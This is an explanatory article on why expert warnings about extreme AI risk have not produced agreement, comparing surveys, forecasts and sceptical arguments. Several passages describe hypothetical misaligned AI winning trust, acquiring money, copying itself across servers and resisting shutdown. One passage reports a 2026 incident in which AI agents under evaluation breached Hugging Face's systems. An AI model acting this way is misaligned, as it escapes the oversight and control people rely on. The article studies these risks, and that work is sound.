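# Why expert warnings about extreme AI risks have not produced agreement on the problem or the remedies, while present-day harms are easier to act on

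## What have experts warned about, and how does it differ from the harm AI already does?

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that can do many kinds of task. They write text and software, produce images and video, and increasingly carry out long jobs on a computer without a person directing each step. People in the field call the most capable current models frontier AI. Since 2023, many of the scientists who developed this technology and the heads of several companies that sell it have warned that future systems could kill huge numbers of people or escape human control. Other scientists find that implausible, and governments have not settled what to do.

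AI already causes harm that can be observed rather than forecast. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scammers who clone the voice of a victim's loved one to get money, and pupils who use "nudify" apps to make pornographic pictures of classmates. The report is a survey of the evidence, written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

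An extreme risk is a possible AI-caused harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. A present-day harm is damage that AI systems now in use have already done to identifiable people or groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) further divides extreme risks into catastrophic ones, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, and existential ones, from which humanity could never recover.

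### The feared routes to catastrophe

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, most warnings are about people turning AI into a weapon or AI that people can no longer control. Researchers also worry that AI could give a very small number of people extreme power.

Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. A biological attack is an extreme example. Someone planning one could use a language model to understand a laboratory procedure, find out why it failed and get advice suited to their situation. One OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology protocols, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. Criminals and state-linked groups already use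 AI in cyberattacks. An extreme cyberattack would cripple a country's financial system or critical infrastructure.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The worry starts from an ordinary engineering difficulty. Developers cannot specify everything they want, and training never covers every situation a system will meet. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent in a game to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A system whose goals conflict with what people intended is called "misaligned". Misalignment hardly matters in a game, but *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes what a far more capable misaligned system might do in pursuit of its goal: win people's trust, acquire money,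 copy itself across the world's servers, and exploit security holes it had written into software itself. The paper also describes a more gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies that fear falling behind hand more decisions to AI and cut back on expensive human checking, until people can no longer intervene effectively.

Experts define loss of control differently. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that AI systems lacked the abilities to cause this. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), applies the term more broadly, to any case where humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The panel was assessing a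 summer 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together outside a laboratory. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

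AI could lead to an extreme concentration of power even if it stays under human control. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that a few powerful actors could use it for automated warfare, pervasive surveillance and personalized mass manipulation. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove as an existential risk. Under such a regime, nearly everyone outside the group controlling the AI would have lost control of their future.

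People often reduce these warnings to a single number, p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Axios points out that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Estimates vary widely, and even two people who give the same figure may expect different outcomes. A probability also doesn't measure how bad the event would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the standard point from risk analysis that an improbable event can be as worrying as a probable one if its consequences are severe enough, and singles out loss of control because it could lead to extinction.

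### How the warnings became public

In the early decades of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the fear that machines might escape human control. That fear reached a mass audience in 2023.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Laboratories and outside experts were to use that time to write shared safety protocols. If the companies did not act quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. The request was narrower than some of the reaction suggested. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it did not seek a ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. More than 30,000 people signed the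 letter. The Decoder highlighted Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. As the six months ended that September, the institute published *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023).

The second text was the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the non-profit Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. No leader of Meta signed. The center added that society must also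 deal with the harm AI was already doing.

Less than two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warning in proposing steps towards global governance of AI, and presented it as what scientists thought. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that this left out deep divisions over whether human-level AI would be a threat or a blessing, and whether AI is on course to transform society at all. A long list of eminent signatories shows that a worry is respectable, but not how many equally eminent people declined to sign or why.

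Bengio, Hinton and colleagues proposed specific measures in an article published in *Science* on 20 May 2024, after posting a first version in October 2023. The 25 authors, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted developers to have to prove that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, and governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems or halt their development. Russell, one of the 25, called it "a consensus paper by leading experts" in a University of Oxford release (2024).

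*Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024) presented a consensus among its authors. In the copy they posted themselves, they wrote that the field lacked agreement on both how exactly extreme risks arise and how to manage them. The abstract printed in *Science* mentions only the lack of agreement on how to manage them. Warnings have continued since, including new ones from Anthropic researchers in September 2026.

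### Agreeing on the problem and agreeing on the remedy

Agreement on the problem covers whether a risk is real, how likely it is and how it would come about, while agreement on the remedy covers which measures to take, who should take them and when. The two texts of spring 2023 show that people can agree on either without agreeing on the other.

Ten weeks after the pause letter called on laboratories like theirs to stop, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement alongside Bengio and Russell, who had also signed the letter. They could sign it because it proposes no measure, names no responsible authority and sets no deadline. Even on the problem it commits a signer to little, since it gives no probability of extinction and doesn't explain how it would happen.

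The pause letter, by contrast, proposes one definite measure, with a technical threshold and a minimum length, and gives a mixture of reasons for it. It asks whether we should let machines flood information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, build minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. Someone who thought the last two concerns were science fiction could still sign because of the concern about propaganda. A similar alliance produced a later letter in October 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice jointly asked for three US policies meant to address current and future harms together.

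Remedies also differ in whether they aim at prevention or resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Preventive measures include screening synthetic DNA orders and a pause, which would prevent a technology at least for a while. Better outbreak detection and sturdier infrastructure would build resilience, and would help whether or not AI contributed to the harm.

### What "present" and "future" leave mixed together

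Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wrote that attending to ongoing harm and to emerging risk is "not a question of either/or", because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. Some critics reply that talk of extinction distracts from harm already under way. Both sides tend to divide harms into present and future, which combines three separate questions: whether a harm has occurred, how large it is, and whether anyone can trace it to a cause. Four cases show how the answers to these questions can vary independently.

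| Case | Has it occurred? | How large is it? | Can anyone trace it to a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfake of a named person | Yes | One victim at a time, many victims in total | The fake itself is evidence; its maker is often hard to find |
| Biased hiring software | Yes | Individual applicants and the groups they belong to | Usually only by comparing many decisions |
| Large job losses | Not in overall employment, on evidence to late 2025 | Possibly millions of people | With difficulty, even afterwards |
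| AI-assisted biological attack | No publicly known case | From a failed attempt to mass death | Perhaps the attack; much less easily the AI's share in it |

Deepfakes come closest to being a purely present-day harm, because each case has an identifiable victim and a specific fake image. Many people have been affected. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. They also note that it is hard to trace an image to its maker, especially when the maker used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately.

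Biased hiring software is just as present but much less visible. Grey and Segerie list it among the local harms that AI already causes, alongside biased lending and leaks of personal data. Rejected applicants see only the rejection, so they may not know that they were harmed. To establish bias, somebody has to compare how the software treated many applicants and show that differences in their qualifications do not explain the result. Even a well-documented harm can be left out of an assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues covered bias in their 2025 edition but omitted it in 2026 because they had narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

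Job losses fit neither definition well. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Other research found that employment fell among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew among their older colleagues. On one online platform, writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. The harm may therefore have begun for some people, but not on the scale that people fear. Job losses on that scale could do enormous harm without killing anyone. They would still be hard to trace to AI, because data on which employers use it are scarce and most studies rely on estimates of which tasks it could do. An employer may also have several reasons for hiring fewer juniors. Grey and Segerie call risks of this type systemic, meaning that responsibility is spread across so many actors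 that the usual ways of holding someone to account no longer fit.

The biological attack has not happened, so there are no victims to count and no disaster has served as a focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that pushes a problem onto the political agenda. Governments can act before the evidence is firm, and perhaps act wrongly, or wait until it may be too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues call this choice the evidence dilemma. The UN panel gave the same warning about AI as a whole in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026.

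Tracing the cause is harder still, because it means estimating marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. Much of the relevant information is already on the internet. Researchers try to measure the difference by comparing how well people do when some have an AI model and others have only a web search. Laws and treaties restrict work on actual weapons, so participants often do harmless substitute tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Earlier studies found that AI helped little or not at all, but they had small samples and used models that soon became outdated. A more recent study found that it helped substantially. None of these studies shows how much trouble an attacker would still have getting the equipment and materials and carrying out the work. Even if investigators recovered an attacker's conversations with a chatbot after an attack, they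 might not be able to tell whether the attacker would have failed without it.

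## How far do AI experts agree about extreme risks?

Surveys are a better guide than open letters to how common these worries are among AI experts, because they also go to researchers who have never taken a public position. Two recent surveys appear to contradict each other. In one, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. In the other, experts gave most of the AI risks they rated at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

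### What AI researchers worry about most

Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It had emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online repository since 2020, and 3,718 of them answered this question. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Each answer could go into up to three categories, so the percentages overlap.

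Malicious use came first, at 10.6%. Incorrect or inappropriate use, which the team labelled "misuse", followed at 9.9%, then misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. Alignment and control, which covers the worry that AI will not act as people intend, came to 4.0%, and existential risk to 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues present the existential risk figure as a sign that long-term, speculative risks get too much attention in the media and in policy.

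That seems right as a statement about priorities, but 3.4% probably understates how many respondents had an extreme risk in mind, because the team sorted such worries into several categories. For example, it put one respondent's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" under disempowerment (1.0%). Still, existential risk, alignment and disempowerment together make up at most 8.4%, which is the total if no answer appeared in more than one of these categories.

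Answers about malicious use are harder to interpret. The sample answer the team printed for this category explicitly dismisses rogue superintelligence, but Karanam, who coded most of the answers, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few of the people who worried about misuse described a specific case. A respondent who wrote about "bad actors" could have been thinking of fraudsters or of an engineered pandemic.

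Researchers' main worries varied with whether they thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and about half (51%) agreed that it was. The team left AGI undefined, but the term usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Existential risk or alignment was the top worry for 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 1% of those who did not. Hype was the top worry for 2% and 10%, respectively. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the fieldwork came before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Some of the people who worried about hype in mid-2024 may have changed their minds since.

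### How likely risk specialists think a catastrophe is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked a different question and used a different kind of expert panel, with 272 members from 37 countries. Each panellist had either worked for at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a think tank, or made at least three research contributions on AI governance and risk.

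The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, see the whole panel's estimates and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this first assuming that governments and organisations would carry on as they were for the next five years.

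On average, panellists gave the catastrophic level a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, where AI systems acquire abilities such as deception, weapons design or spreading copies of themselves. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, and concentration of power at 18.0%. When panellists assumed that governments and organisations would take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

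These alarming figures are easy to overinterpret because the study defined catastrophe broadly. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. A loss of $100 billion in which nobody died would be a serious economic event, but far less severe than mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some panellists may have focused on financial loss because it was the easiest harm to quantify.

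The published figures are also averages, which a few very high estimates can raise, and between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. The 18 probabilities cannot be added together because a single disaster could fall under several categories.

Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that produced far lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The tournaments counted only catastrophes that killed about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi threshold for deaths. Financial losses alone, however large, did not qualify.

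### Why both results can be true

The UCL team asked each respondent for one worry, which meant comparing AI's dangers, while Saeri and colleagues asked for the probability of each danger separately. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

Even within the Delphi panel, answers were scattered when Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of panellists, ahead of concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). If panellists had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so even the top risk was picked only about twice as often as chance would predict. Dangerous capabilities had the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, yet nearly four in five panellists left it out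 of their top three. Part of that gap may exist because only people who claimed expertise in a risk estimated its probability, while the whole panel chose the top concerns.

An older and larger survey found the same combination. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes such as human extinction. When some of the same researchers rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserved, false information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

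### How the wording changes the number

AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by randomly giving each respondent one of three versions of a question about extinction. The first was about the probability that AI progress would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second covered only cases in which this happened because people could not control advanced AI. The third added a 100-year limit to the first.

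The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. Taken literally, the first two are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is one of several ways in which AI could cause extinction and so cannot be more probable than all of them combined. But the two groups' answers were closer than the medians suggest, with 47% of the first group and 51% of the second giving a probability of at least 10%. People favour round numbers, so that small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. A median of 5% is therefore only a rough indication of what researchers think.

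Other changes of wording have had much larger effects. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes an experiment in which respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys and wrote the FAQ, doubts that this undermines the 5% figure. She knows of only one such result, and argues that someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1%. This is a reasonable defence of the median, but it also implies that many of the lowest answers may be uninformative.

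Researchers can also ask about risk without asking for a probability. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguists, 36% of whom agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some of the 64% who disagreed may still have thought the risk was above zero, because people differ on how likely something has to be before they call it plausible.

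### Forecasters who had to defend their numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, giving participants months to consider questions about human extinction that most survey respondents answer in a few minutes. The participants were 80 experts, about 30 of them specialists in AI, and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurately predicting short-term events. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for persuasive arguments. Because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

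The two groups still disagreed widely. According to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

The evidence so far does not settle which group forecasts better. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters by more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. That is a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' low risk estimates, though someone can misjudge a benchmark score and still be right that extinction is very unlikely.

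The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the newest figures, from the panel's ninth wave (19 May to 10 June 2026), and compares two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one. A single risk estimate therefore omits much of what determines it unless the forecaster also says how fast they expect AI to advance.

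Much of the apparent conflict between the panels disappears when they are asked about events of roughly the same size. In the same wave, the institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 15% by 2031, which is close to many of the Delphi estimates for individual risks.

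| Who estimated, and when | What counts | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in Forecasting Research Institute panel, mid-2026 | AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | 21.5% (average) |
| Experts in Forecasting Research Institute panel, mid-2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
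| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, from Hadshar | The same | 2030 | 0.35% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, from Hadshar | The same | 2030 | 0.01% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament, from Hadshar | The same | 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, from Hadshar | The same | 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |

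All the estimates are medians except the Delphi figure, which is an average. Data collection for the newest one ended before the Hugging Face breach of summer 2026, so none of the estimates reflects experts' reactions to it.

### Who gets asked, and who answers

The UCL team and AI Impacts approached people who publish on AI, most of whom do not study its dangers, while Saeri and colleagues sought people who do. Machine-learning researchers know how the systems work, but Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Risk specialists know those ideas well, but some of them presumably chose the field because they were already worried.

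Volunteering can skew a sample further. Of the 272 Delphi panellists, 163 came through direct invitations or a colleague's nomination. The rest came through professional networks or a public form that allowed self-nomination. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer to assess AI risk may be more worried about it than experts in general.

Self-selection might have a large effect on survey answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the views of people who had chosen to attend an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The audience answered more than two years after the researchers, and the question differed slightly, so self-selection may not account for all of the difference.

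AI Impacts tried harder than most to avoid drawing mainly people who were already worried. It wrote to about 20,000 authors, described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered payment. The best evidence that this worked comes from respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They had no obvious reason to use the survey to raise an alarm, and their median estimate was also 5%.

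O'Donovan and colleagues point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk. They also argue that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and divided they are. The concern about privileged knowledge is persuasive, because a respondent who has never thought about extinction will still type a number if a form asks for one. The claim that the survey hides uncertainty and division is less persuasive, because Grace and colleagues published the spread of answers along with the medians, and it is very wide.

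In return, AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey for a response rate of 4%, against 15% for its own. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, whereas the 4% leaves out people who finished the UCL survey but whose answers the team did not use. Counting everyone who finished, the rates are about 14% for AI Impacts and 5% for UCL. In both surveys, the great majority of the researchers invited did not take part, so nobody knows exactly what they think.

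### Individual estimates of p(doom)

The best-known estimates come from individuals speaking in interviews or online, and they range from almost zero to near certainty. Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, but Grey and Segerie list LeCun's estimate as below 0.01%, Hinton's as 10–20% and Bengio's as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said 10–25%. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, estimates 46%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most insistent people to warn of the danger, estimates above 95%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, has said 99.9% or higher.

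Few of these figures refer to a precise event with a deadline, but there is a recent exception. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%. That is far above the median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 expert panel, which was 5% for a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if AI advanced rapidly.

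Hinton has told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios. LeCun also calls any such figure a wild guess, though he insists that doom is much less likely than nuclear war. The estimates of these two founders of the field differ by a factor of at least a thousand, but both agree that nobody has a method for calculating the right one.

The tournament showed that bringing together people with opposing views may not make their estimates converge. The gap can be even wider when organisers choose participants for their disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

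### Widespread concern without a shared estimate

Concern about extreme outcomes is common among AI researchers. In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Of the 68% who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median estimate for such outcomes was also 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the concern predates the attention that followed ChatGPT. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its FAQ lists the results as "coming soon".

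Researchers can share this concern and still think outsiders exaggerate it. In the 2023 survey, 55% said that people's fears about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet 70% wanted society to give more priority to research on making AI safe, up from 49% in 2016. Even the tournament's two camps agreed to some extent about what to do. When asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among efforts to prevent existential risks, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share.

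Experts also broadly agree about who should deal with the danger. For nearly all 24 risks, the Delphi panel held the developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and it gave similar ratings to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but placed much less responsibility on the public. Two-thirds of the researchers in the UCL survey likewise agreed that people who create AI systems should answer for their effects. These findings leave open what those responsible should do, and the Delphi study did not ask which precautions would work. When AI Impacts asked researchers what pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose a slower pace than the current one, 39% a faster one and 27% the current one.

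No probability estimate has nearly as much support. Saeri and colleagues found that their panellists disagreed most about how much weight to give to catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement among experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. That result covers all the questions put to the panel, most of which were not about catastrophe.

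## What exactly do the experts disagree about?

The argument for extreme risk depends on four premises: AI's abilities will keep growing fast, developers cannot reliably set or check an AI's aims, a failure could be irreversible, and defences will not keep pace. The fear of losing control depends on all four, but the fear of misuse does not require the premise about aims, since an attacker would be dangerous even with a perfectly obedient AI.

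Moderate differences over each premise can produce very large differences in the final estimate. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up at about 41%, while someone who gives each one 30% ends up at 0.8%, about fifty times lower. People also disagree about whether extinction or survival requires a long chain of events. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) collected the best arguments of the concerned and sceptical forecasters in the adversarial collaboration, whose final estimates were 20% and 0.12%. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while one concerned participant thought many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

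### The four premises and the objections to them

People who expect AI's abilities to keep growing fast usually point to trends. One concerned forecaster estimated that AI methods become ten times more efficient every two years, and that increased spending adds another tenfold gain. One objection is that trends end. A respondent to Field's survey of AI experts remarked that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would eventually require transistors smaller than physics allows. The inventor Ray Kurzweil answers that each technology levels off, but its successor starts a new and steeper climb. Fisher and Severini regard that as a belief about history that knowledge of today's AI cannot confirm. They recall that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted from the growth of coal extraction that technological progress would look like a straight line to infinity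 by 2025.

So far, people who expected the trend to continue have been less wrong. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) that systems from two Chinese companies got perfect scores a year later. Other abilities may improve more slowly, but few of the forecasters doubted where the trend was heading. The median sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance.

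The premise about aims relies heavily on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to develop the same sub-goals. A system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs Yann LeCun's objection from a podcast interview. LeCun thinks people want to dominate because they are a social species. He sees no significant incentive for developers to build that desire into AI, but he does see an incentive to make AI submissive. He also compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by refining the design over decades, without first inventing a general theory of safety.

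However, instrumental convergence doesn't require a desire to dominate. An AI could resist being switched off simply because it couldn't then finish its task. Forecasters also disagreed about how an advanced AI would behave, though both sides were guessing about systems that nobody has built. Some sceptics thought it was as likely to be benevolent as malevolent. A concerned participant replied that preserving human civilisation and its autonomy is a very narrow target, which an AI would almost certainly miss unless people had aimed it there.

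Roman Yampolskiy sets such a high standard for safety because people can recover from most cyberattacks but not from extinction. The sceptics' best reply was that killing everyone is extremely hard, because people live in so many places and conditions. That explains only part of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1% and the median concerned participant said 32%. Those estimates differ by a factor of 32, compared with about 170 for existential catastrophe.

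A failure could also be irreversible without killing anyone. The adversarial collaboration counted only extinction or a collapse of population or economic output lasting at least a million years. Its headline figures therefore leave out a future in which people live comfortably but never regain control from AI.

LeCun expects many developers to build advanced AI at the same time, so that people can use good systems to defend against rogue ones. He expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative messages much as spam filters block junk, and points out that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Concerned forecasters replied that competition gives companies and countries reasons to neglect safety. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because it includes only dangers that left enough people alive to develop countermeasures.

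### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform society over decades, as those did.

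Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Many people who fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, assume that a sufficiently capable system would inevitably gain power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead concentrate on preventing it from gaining power.

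Some experts think AI will change the world slowly, because somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The health-software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signals it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

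Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI tools. They concede that chess is an exception, because a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine, but they think few important tasks depend so heavily on fast calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

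If that is right, control becomes an ordinary engineering problem. Operators can audit a system, monitor it, restrict its access to what a task requires and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a safety threshold, all without knowing whether its aims are good. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that such control doesn't seem particularly hard to achieve.

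They limit their claims by leaving out military AI, describing what they consider the median outcome, and not trying to predict what might follow the advanced AI they describe. Their essay also does not argue against AI regulation in general. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

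Events up to late 2026 fit their account of the wider economy fairly well. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it daily. Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported that October.

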